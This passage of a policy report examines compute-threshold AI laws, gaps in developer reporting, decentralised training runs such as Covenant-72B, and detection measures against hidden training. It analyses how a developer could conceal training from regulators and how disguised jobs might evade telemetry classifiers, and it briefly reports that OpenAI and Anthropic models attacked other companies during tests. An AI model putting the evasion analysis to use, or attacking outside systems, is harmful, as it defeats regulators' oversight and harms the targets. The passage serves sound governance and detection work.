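| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million |
| Cluster of 758 H100s (a mid-sized example) | 758 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $3.6 million |
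| Run at the EU threshold | 2,900 | 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million |
| Run at the state threshold | 29,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million |
| Cluster of 10²⁰ operations per second (the revoked order) | 101,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $490 million |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. A run would need twice as many chips if utilisation fell to 20 percent, and fewer if the chips were newer. The cost covers only the final run and excludes staff and earlier experiments.

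On these figures, $10 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU threshold is just above what a small actor could afford, while the state threshold is well within the range of intermediate actors. A developer with between $14 million and $140 million to spend on a run could cross the EU threshold but not the state one. It would have to notify the European Commission if it meant to sell the model in Europe, but it would have no frontier duties in California.

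A cluster just large enough to be reportable under the revoked order could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. A developer willing to wait 100 days would have needed less than a third as many chips, and would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

### Why frontier companies mostly report

A $1 million penalty is too small to explain why a frontier company files its reports. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1 million every ten minutes. The EU's 3 percent penalty is more serious, but it makes sense for large companies to report even where the fine is trivial, because the other terms in the deterrence condition all favour reporting.

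The major developers would gain little by refusing to report. According to SB 53's findings, they had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, so sending these documents to an authority would take little extra work. Anthropic supported SB 53 while several industry groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which mandates audits. Support for a bill is only indirect evidence, because a company might back a mild law to head off a stricter one or to burden its rivals. Still, companies that expected reporting to be a heavy burden would probably have opposed it.

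A frontier company would also find it difficult to hide a large training run, because its largest sites are visible from outside and regulators can see that it has the capacity for one. If the company reported no large models, regulators would have a reason to ask what the sites were for.

A company that hid a run would risk much more than the fine. The Commission can take a model off the EU market, and business customers want a supplier's product to stay available. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had caused security incidents, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes a recall as the strongest measure in the AI Act. Investors could also sue if they had relied on false statements by the company, and a company about to go public has particular reason to avoid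 such lawsuits.

A frontier training run also involves many staff, any of whom might object to hiding it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer who maintains the chips may fall outside this protection and have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

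These pressures are strongest for companies with famous products and large offices, and weaker for an intermediate actor with a few dozen loyal staff, private backers and no product on sale. So a high compliance rate among frontier companies would be little evidence of how a less visible developer would respond to the same law.

### What their reports leave out

A developer can file every required document and still leave the authority badly informed. It writes the documents itself, and it may remove trade secrets and details that could weaken its security. California prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Its law gives no agency a routine way to check the training compute behind a model.

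Illinois will check more from 2028, when an independent auditor can see the unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the payment can't depend on the findings and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers whether the company met the law's transparency duties and whether its internal controls work, but it isn't designed to search for training runs the company never mentioned. The Commission can go further and evaluate a model itself when the information it receives is inadequate.

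Internal use is a larger gap. The states require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others, and giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count. A company could therefore use an unreleased model for months to write software or help design its successor without publishing a report. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but smaller frontier developers don't have to. The summaries are confidential and need not describe the training run.

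The state laws' definition of a critical safety incident leaves out events that an authority would probably want to know about. Theft of a model's weights (the parameters that training produces) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A covert theft by a foreign intelligence service might therefore never count, though it would give that service's government a frontier model without a training run.

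Loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that their models attacked other companies during tests (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Such an attack could fall outside the state definitions if nobody is hurt and the damage is modest. The EU requires companies to report incidents immediately, and the Commission asked both companies for information.

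### Small actors are exempt on purpose

California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced developers "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP does this without a formal exemption, because a university group can't pay $140 million for a run that large. New York also explicitly exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities, but this would matter only if one of them obtained an unusually large public cluster.

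Leaving small actors out also protects the quality of oversight. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP equals about 29 H100s running for 100 days, which would cost $140,000 at the assumed price. Universities, startups and hobbyists could cross it, and most would be doing nothing an authority needs to examine. Watching them would leave the authority less time for larger actors.

The exemption also applies to small, specialised models that could do serious harm. Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models covered some of these, but none of the three state laws has a similar exception. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance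 that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that lawmakers should rely less on the properties of individual models and apply the main duties to large developers as organisations. The trigger could be annual spending on AI research and development of, for example, $1 billion. Financial regulation offers a precedent, since supervisors examine a bank as a whole instead of waiting for each risky loan.

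One argument for a spending threshold is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers increasingly improve models after pre-training, or let them use more compute when answering a question. A fixed compute threshold can therefore exclude a capable model and include a mediocre one. A spending threshold avoids having to decide, model by model, which kinds of compute count.

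They also argue that many risks come from how a company behaves across all its projects. It might protect its research secrets badly, ignore warnings from staff, or rely heavily on models it hasn't released. A rule that applies separately to each released model handles this conduct poorly. A startup would know it was exempt until it grew, even if it trained an unusually good model.

An entity threshold has another advantage when training spreads over many sites, because a company that moves a run from one data centre to twelve still has the same total spending and revenue. Its duties don't change, and the authority doesn't have to decide whether the sites form a single cluster. Splitting a project among subsidiaries doesn't avoid those duties either if the law combines affiliates' accounts, as California's does.

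But the approach works only for developers whose size an authority can see. At the assumed rental price, a new company with no revenue and $300 million from private investors could afford a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the state threshold. California, New York and Illinois would not treat it as large because it had no revenue in the previous year, so it would face none of their civil penalties for failing to report. A spending threshold of $1 billion would also exempt it. The EU, however, could fine it up to €15 million if it broke the rules after releasing the model there.

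New York's amendment widened this gap. The original definition used compute, so it could have reached a well-funded company before it sold anything, but the new one applies only once a company has revenue. California and Illinois likewise can penalize only developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so their laws reach fewer developers than either threshold would alone. Lawmakers could instead make either threshold sufficient. A large company would then have duties even if its models fell below a compute threshold, and a startup with no revenue would have duties once it trained a large enough model.

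That change would do little to expose a hidden developer. Revenue and spending figures come from accounts, and a front company can falsify its accounts or file none in the authority's jurisdiction. Spending is probably harder to conceal than revenue, because chip and electricity suppliers keep their own records. However, none of the four laws requires those suppliers to report a customer's training run.

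## Whom does distributed training newly enable?

As of December 2026, no published training run over the internet appears to have come near a compute threshold in current law. The largest used about a twentieth of the compute that obliges a developer to notify the European Commission. Most groups that train over the internet are startups and cryptocurrency projects that want publicity. A regulator has more reason to worry about richer actors who want to avoid attention, whose ability to do so depends heavily on the threshold.

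### What developers have trained over the internet

Only approved contributors could take part in INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in late 2024. Nous Research, another startup, applied the same restriction to Consilience, a model four times the size. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave at will. The company Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in cryptocurrency. According to Templar Research, the project's blog, the run began in September 2025, and the developers announced the finished model the following March. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) puts the run's training compute at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times INTELLECT-1's.

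| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Anyone with suitable hardware |
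| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Rented machines |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The compute figures for Consilience, Orion-100B and Pluralis-8B are estimates from the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

Covenant-72B is a competent model by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that a user would have been happy with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

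Parameter counts can make a training run over the internet look larger than it was. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about one seven-hundredth of the compute. Its developer stopped training after two days to save money, and Cruz presents the run in *Orion-100B* as a demonstration that the system works. The company 0G advertises a method tested at 107 billion parameters, but in its own comparison with Covenant-72B, it describes the method as a framework, not a finished model.

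BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), from a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, describes a run due in May 2026 to train a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B. Nobody appears to have completed it. From June to August, participants in the same part of the network competed to improve an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Each contestant trained the current best version further, and the result replaced that version only if it predicted text measurably better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* counts 203 replacements in 70 days. A 110-billion-parameter successor was still untrained when greyAll posted a copy in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

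Contestants in the competition chose their own data, hardware and training time, and the published description gives no total for compute. If a model trained this way became large enough to matter, perhaps nobody would know when it crossed the model threshold.

These projects showed that strangers can pool hardware that no single party owns. None of them needed to train over the internet to afford the compute. At the illustrative price used earlier, $2 per H100 per hour, an ordinary data centre could have supplied Covenant-72B's training compute for about $700,000 and Pluralis-8B's for less than $40,000, both within a small actor's budget.

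### Why compute is a tighter limit than bandwidth

A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that if contributors with such connections trained a 671-billion-parameter model and exchanged full updates after every batch of data, each exchange would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, so training would last roughly 5,000 years.

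Developers have found ways to send far less data. Covenant-72B's contributors each trained alone for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the largest changes to the model, heavily rounded. Each contributor saved what it left out and added it to later updates, so little information was lost. Compression made each exchange 146 times smaller and, combined with the 30 steps between exchanges, cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000. According to Rahman, the machines spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so a faster connection would have helped very little.

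The later stages of training are easier to distribute. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Contributors can produce attempts with a model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest version. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributing machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. This kind of training can count towards California's threshold.

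Spreading training across sites still wastes some compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which using eight sites instead of one reduced performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, a developer would need about six times as much compute as in a single data centre to get the same performance.

Epoch AI concludes that developers will find it harder to assemble enough hardware than to connect it. Covenant-72B's training supports this, since its developers had to extend the schedule when fewer contributors took part than planned. Each contributor also needed a server that cost about $50 an hour to rent, which Cruz argues excluded almost everyone. BlockEden.xyz counts more than 70 contributors and Import AI about 20, but the higher figure may include everyone who took part at any time.

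Pluralis Research tried to widen participation by splitting the model among contributors' machines, so that each held only a part. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days at 63 percent of the efficiency of a data centre. This opened the run to many more people, but the machines together supplied only about a twentieth of the compute used for Covenant-72B. No contributor ever held the complete model, which further complicates a regulator's task.

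### How far these networks could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. They were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest ordinary runs, which were growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to happen, because decentralised developers probably won't be able to gather enough compute this decade.

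Growth seems to have slowed since then. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, and no larger training run over the internet appears to have followed it by December 2026. If the record had grown 20-fold a year from Consilience, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. One slow year is weak evidence against a trend that began in 2020, and a single well-funded network could restore the trend. But the slowdown is consistent with Epoch AI's view that compute is the main constraint.

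To estimate an upper limit, Epoch AI looked at two projects that had gathered large amounts of computing power from the public. The first was Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. That is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of California's.

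The second comparison was with Bitcoin, whose network uses about $30 billion of machines and infrastructure. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough to train a model with around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI infers from these comparisons that existing networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and could keep growing rapidly for another three to six years.

The Bitcoin figure is useful for comparing investment, but it doesn't measure hardware that could switch to AI, because Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train these models. Bitcoin's contributors also expect to earn money, so a training network would have to pay them by selling something, perhaps access to the model or a cryptocurrency whose value depends on it. The Folding@home figure may be a better guide to what volunteers would supply, though fewer people might volunteer for a commercial model than for medical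 research.

Epoch AI also points out that the world has about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, and that the largest single site has less than 2 percent of it. Much of the rest could be idle at any given time. But five large companies own most of this hardware and have little reason to lend it to outsiders who want to compete with them.

A network that recruits thousands of contributors has to advertise, so an authority could learn of it without relying on satellite images or permits. Such networks matter to a regulator more because they may have no one in charge than because they are secret. Epoch AI argues that they put a lower limit on the size of model a government can regulate, if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres.

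### What a secret run on small sites would cost

An actor that wanted secrecy would probably buy its own hardware instead of recruiting the public. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a well-resourced developer doing this under a strict treaty. In the simulation, the hardware needed to exceed 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP on small unregistered sites would cost about $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion, respectively.

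The estimates cover hardware but not staff, electricity or failed experiments. Rahman fitted the model's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B later provided a useful check at a larger scale, but the 10²⁶ FLOP case needs about 200 times its compute. Rahman considers the broad finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

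The low prices also depend on long training runs. The simulation allows up to two years, and a developer who wanted to finish in six months would need at least four times as much hardware for the same compute. A longer run is cheaper, but it gives employees more time to report it and inspectors more time to find it. At today's pace of progress, it would also produce an outdated model. Rahman puts the longest sensible run in the current market at about four and a half months, because a developer who started later would get better chips and algorithms. The two-year limit assumes that a treaty has slowed progress in both.

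Secrecy also makes the compute less useful. A secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly that much to train GPT-4, released in 2023, though a new model would benefit from better algorithms. At the 10²⁵ threshold, a secret run would match about 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of central training, and the loss becomes small only near 10²⁴ FLOP.

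Losses like these explain why the price rises about 120-fold from the EU threshold to California's, although the compute rises only tenfold. Adding sites makes each one less productive, so the developer has to add even more sites.

For a run at the EU threshold, Rahman finds that dispersal roughly triples the hardware cost. About $20 million of the $31 million is therefore the extra cost of hiding, the term E in the deterrence condition. A developer that would gain less than this from avoiding the rule should report even if it does not fear being caught.

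### Which class each threshold exposes

Comparing Rahman's estimates with the classes of actor shows that lowering a threshold changes who could cross it unseen.

| Model threshold | Rental cost of an ordinary run | Hardware cost of a secret run | Class newly able to cross it unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | $1.6 million | Small actors |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | $31 million | Intermediate actors |
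| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | $3.8 billion | Frontier companies and states only |

The two cost columns show that an intermediate actor can afford to cross California's threshold openly but not on small hidden sites. The columns are not directly comparable, though, because a buyer still owns the chips after the run.

This result depends on Rahman's assumption that an authority registers even small clusters and actively searches for unregistered ones, which forces the developer to spread its hardware very thinly. No law in force in 2026 requires anyone to register a cluster. Costs rise much less steeply when sites can be larger, so an intermediate actor might today cross 10²⁶ FLOP undetected for far less than $3.8 billion. A model threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would prevent intermediate actors from training secretly only if it were combined with a cluster threshold.

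Small actors become a concern at 10²⁴ FLOP, where a secret run costs little more than an open one. No current law sets a general threshold that low, but the treaty proposal Rahman tested would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its enforcers would have to monitor universities, hobbyists and new startups, because many of them could afford a run that breaks the ban.

Frontier companies could afford all three runs but have little reason to do them. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about 13 times the $3.8 billion in the last row. But the $3.8 billion run would produce a model that a company could match openly with about $29 million of rented compute. Epoch AI also expects frontier companies to avoid training over the ordinary internet, because they can build more efficient data centres.

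These companies use distributed training mainly to get more electricity than a single location can supply, and to keep training when equipment fails. NVIDIA reports training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart at over 96 percent of the speed of a single data centre. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method that lets the other groups of chips continue when one group fails. Epoch AI has sketched a much larger project, which Rahman summarises as 23 data centres joined by 4,800 km of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts. Sites on that scale would still be easy to see from outside.

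A government might value secrecy enough to accept the computing power that distributed training wastes. But it could also use military sites that domestic regulators have no right to inspect, so distributed training expands its options less than a private actor's. The method mainly helps a government whose foreign rivals are watching for large new buildings.

### Who the intermediate actors are

The intermediate class includes startups, wealthy individuals and front companies, and may include open training networks. An authority has far more power over some of these actors than others, even when their budgets are almost identical.

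Startups are the easiest to deter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026), Prime Intellect's investors include the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. At the illustrative rental price, the $130 million it raised would buy a run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though no company would spend all its money that way. Prime Intellect has identifiable managers, and it could lose these investors in a scandal. It also doesn't train only over the internet. It trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project than INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting. A startup that can afford a proper data centre may have no reason to distribute its training except to avoid a rule.

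Wealthy individuals can pay for large runs without persuading investors or lenders, so fewer people need to know about them. The clearest recent example is a run that Open Athena announced in September 2026, using compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens. This implies about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a single gift, five times Covenant-72B's compute. Anyone can follow this run live, but a donor who wanted secrecy could pay for the same amount of compute. An authority's reach would then depend on where the donor lived and kept their assets.

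Open networks are hard to classify by budget. Pluralis had raised only $7.6 million when Fortune (2025) profiled it, so its own funds make it a small actor, but its contributors supply their own hardware. The runs completed so far have used amounts of compute that a small actor could buy. If these networks grew as much as Epoch AI thinks possible, their combined resources would put them in the intermediate class or above.

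An authority can easily find an open network but may struggle to stop it. Covenant-72B's contributors were anonymous, but they relied on storage from Cloudflare, an American company, to exchange updates, and on a validator (a program that checks contributions) to select whose work to include. The authority could approach Cloudflare or whoever ran the validator. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder accused one of Bittensor's co-founders of controlling the network centrally. BlockEden.xyz reports that contributors then restarted Covenant AI's projects from public code without a central operator. If that account is right, penalising the company would not have ended its projects.

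Front companies are the hardest to deter because their owners are hidden and they have few assets to seize. None is publicly known to have trained a large model across dispersed sites, so they are included here only because they could afford to and would lose little if caught.

### Is a deliberate evasion on record?

There appears to be no public case of a developer spreading a training run over many sites to avoid a reporting rule. Rahman treats such evasion as hypothetical and calls its extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present. The developers of the internet runs described above published their results, and those runs can't count as compute structuring under current law because even Covenant-72B's total training compute was far below the EU threshold.

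The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful evasion would leave no public record and authorities have had little time to look for one. Stronger evidence is that most developers have had nothing to gain from evasion. Current rules require documents and notifications, and a developer can avoid the EU's duties by keeping its model off the European market.

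That could change if governments forbade the runs they learned about. Rahman thinks developers may accept the extra cost if regulation becomes an obstacle. They would have less reason to do so if an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) already offered a similar capability. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also affect projects that train in public. Covenant-72B used about half that amount, so an open network could cross the limit with its next model.

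## Which measures would make reporting rules bind on intermediate actors?

A developer that wants to hide a training run won't report it, so an authority has to learn about the run from someone else. An intermediate actor can't make its own chips, so it has to rent them from a cloud provider or buy them and pay staff to keep them running. These suppliers and staff could tell an authority a great deal, but none of the four laws described earlier requires suppliers to do so.

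Most measures that would bring in this information raise the chance of detection, p. That is enough to deter a startup with a reputation and money to lose. A front company with almost nothing to lose will be deterred only if hiding becomes more expensive (a higher E) or the authority finds something worth taking (a higher S).

### Adding up linked sites and accounts

An aggregation rule requires a developer to add up the compute from every site and account used for a project before comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose a company trains one model through five cloud accounts held by different subsidiaries and uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each. Every account is below the EU threshold, but the total of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above it. A model threshold should already cover this case, because the compute counts towards the model wherever the developer bought it. Cluster thresholds have a larger gap.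 President Biden's revoked order would have treated two linked data centres as separate clusters, though at least one US export rule now counts linked data centres together.

A proposed treaty defines a cluster much more broadly, as chips that are in the same place, share a fast connection, or work on a job together over any network. MIRI, where Rahman works, reproduces this definition in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The definition covers distributed training, but MIRI acknowledges that a ban is not always enforceable. If inspectors found one small site, its operators could deny that it was doing anything prohibited.

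An aggregation rule, which counts a developer's computing across all sites together, does little to help investigators find hidden runs. Once they have linked the sites, however, the developer can no longer claim that each was small enough to be exempt. Legislators could also make it an offence to split a run deliberately to avoid reporting, as US law does for cash transactions.

Drafters need a test for which accounts belong together. A common-ownership test would cover subsidiaries but miss front companies with hidden owners and open networks that nobody owns. A test of whether the accounts contributed to the same model could cover both, but investigators would need evidence of the joint work.

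The total also depends on what developers have to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that some recommended accounting practices would let developers leave out substantial amounts of compute. One such practice is ignoring discarded branches, which are versions of a model that a developer partly trained and then abandoned. The paper supports counting the compute used to prepare data and to train any "teacher" model whose outputs help train another model. It would exclude openly available resources, so that small laboratories don't have to research the history of every public model they use. But a developer who fine-tunes a public model would then not have to count the compute used to train it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists fine-tuning among the known loopholes, because a developer can improve an already trained model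 while using less compute than the threshold.

A company with one large project could keep these records easily. A university would find it harder if the rule added up every job on campus, where dozens of unrelated groups might be training models. Drafters can avoid this by writing the rule to add up only the jobs that contribute to the same model.

### Customer identification by cloud providers

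Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommend that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of compute to check who their customers are, as banks must. In such schemes, according to Ansari, a provider verifies who owns and runs the customer and what it says the chips are for. Egan and Heim would also have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers can do this through their standard billing, as Heim and Egan explain in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*.

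A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. On the assumptions used earlier, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour of training, so a run at the EU threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and a run at California's takes about 70 million. A warning set at a quarter of the EU threshold would trigger after 1.75 million chip-hours, which cost $3.5 million at the illustrative price, and few university groups would come near that amount.

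Without such checks, an authority may learn about a customer only by luck. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The university's use of the chips became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

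The US Commerce Department has proposed a customer identification rule that would require cloud providers to verify identities, keep records and make sure foreign resellers of their services do the same (ChinaTalk, *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*). The comment period closed in April 2024, when Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of the year. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues still considered work on customer identification too slow to counter the risk of compute structuring.

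Customer identification misses anyone who owns their chips and customers of providers outside the regime. An American rule would have limited force abroad, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese companies could legally lease compute from clouds in third countries as well as from American ones. A front company whose paperwork is in order may also pass the checks, although a provider that must identify the real owners has a reason to ask who they are.

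Each provider sees only its own share of a customer's work. If a customer divided a run of 7 million chip-hours equally among eight providers, each would record 875,000 hours, too few to trigger a warning. Kryś and colleagues think runs split across providers will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. But several of the largest providers also develop AI models, and a startup could reasonably object if Google told Amazon how much compute the startup was buying. Providers could instead send their records to an authority, which would add them up and keep them confidential.

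Customers might also object that a provider would have to read their work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers largely already have enough non-confidential information to estimate how much compute a job uses and whether it is training a model or running one. Relying on this information would protect a customer's code and data, but it would still reveal that a company is preparing a large training run. That is a commercial secret, so the authority would need strict limits on who could see the records.

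### Detecting a run that a customer has split

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, set out a method that cloud providers could use. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that they can measure each job without reading its contents, know who their customers are, and share information about large jobs with each other or a central body. It also assumes that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist count the method as a success if an evader would need three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

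The provider first sorts jobs by their total operations, their speed and the rate at which the machines exchange data. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds set limits on all three measures, and as potential training if it exceeds any of them. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because each piece of a split run uses fewer operations than the whole run. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

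The provider then looks at each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It adds up jobs that follow one another, along with parallel jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. Suppose a customer runs four jobs in succession, each using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each is below the legal threshold, but they total 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the provider marks the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job can only add activity to it, because the training still needs the same number of operations. They admit one failure case, in which parallel jobs can train while exchanging almost no data. They considered this unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite used models of up to 1 billion parameters. Contributors have since trained a much larger model, Covenant-72B, with very little traffic, though it is still far below frontier scale. Kryś and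 colleagues also think developers could probably mask the pattern of their exchanges.

The paper argues for the method but does not test it on data, and two of the method's premises fit intermediate actors badly. A run at the EU threshold needs only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, so an intermediate actor could choose from many more than ten providers. The method also adds up jobs by customer, so it would not combine the work of two front companies that appeared unrelated unless the identity checks had already revealed their common owner.

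Ansari reports that RAND reached a similar conclusion through a game-theoretic analysis. RAND recommends combining compute-based detection with methods that don't measure compute, such as customer identification. Ansari also noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested whether providers could recognise training that a customer was trying to disguise.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) carried out such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine built-in readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. These readings reveal nothing about a customer's code or data, and collecting them doesn't slow the job. They then used a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) to predict from the readings whether each run was training.

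The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall. To see how it would handle unfamiliar disguises, the researchers repeatedly left one of 20 families of disguise out of its training and tested it on that family. Its accuracy averaged 92.2 percent across these tests, which included disguises the researchers had designed by studying earlier versions of the classifier. On the hardest disguised jobs, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent.

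These results support the assumption that providers can usually recognise training, but an evader needs only one disguise that works. The runs also averaged only about five minutes of chip time, on machines with at most eight chips, while a run at the EU threshold would last months. A longer run gives a provider more chances to detect training, although a successful disguise might keep working throughout.

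The classifier also wrongly labelled about 3 percent of other jobs as training. A provider that checked 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms, so it would need to screen out small customers first. Even a correct result shows only that a customer is training a model, which is legal. The authority would still have to link the jobs and compare the total with what the customer reported. If the suspect owns the hardware, the chips would also need to be tamper-resistant, because the owner could otherwise falsify the readings.

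### Registering chips and checking where they are

A chip registry would cover the buyers that cloud rules miss. Each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and its owner would have to report acquiring it, selling it or taking it out of service. The authority could then see that a company owned 5,000 chips even if it kept them in 50 places. Chipmakers could register new chips at the factory. This would involve few sites, as Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips in 2023.

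Rahman considers a registry especially effective against distributed training, which needs more chips because it is less efficient. The argument is sound for the largest runs but weaker for intermediate actors. On the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, companies outside the five largest owners hold about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if a registry listed 99.9 percent of those, about 4,600 would be missing, more than the 2,900 needed for an ordinary run at the EU threshold. An evader would still have to find the unlisted chips and buy them from many owners, which would take time and might attract attention.

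A plain registry relies on owners to tell the truth about where their chips are, and location verification would check what they report. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the server sends the challenge must have come from a chip within 300 km. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

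Location checks based on timing alone can show that a chip has probably left the country, or that many chips have stopped responding. Either would give investigators a lead. Such checks are too imprecise to identify a building, although Rahman expects location checks to let an authority track down individual sites.

Chips already sold are the main difficulty. Rahman says current hardware lacks these mechanisms, and owners can add them later only if the chips have suitable firmware. Ansari is more optimistic about H100s, which contain secure components that could support location checks. Either way, many older chips would stay outside the system for the rest of their working lives, and developers can combine old and new chips in one run. A registry without location checks could begin sooner, and owners could be given a deadline to declare the chips they already have. Declarations from the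 five largest owners alone would cover most of the world's compute.

Registration should place little burden on honest owners if it covers only data-centre chips, which would exclude gamers and most hobbyists. Companies might worry more about a leak, because a list of chip locations would be useful to thieves and foreign intelligence services. The authority could reduce that risk by recording only each chip's region until it had grounds for an investigation.

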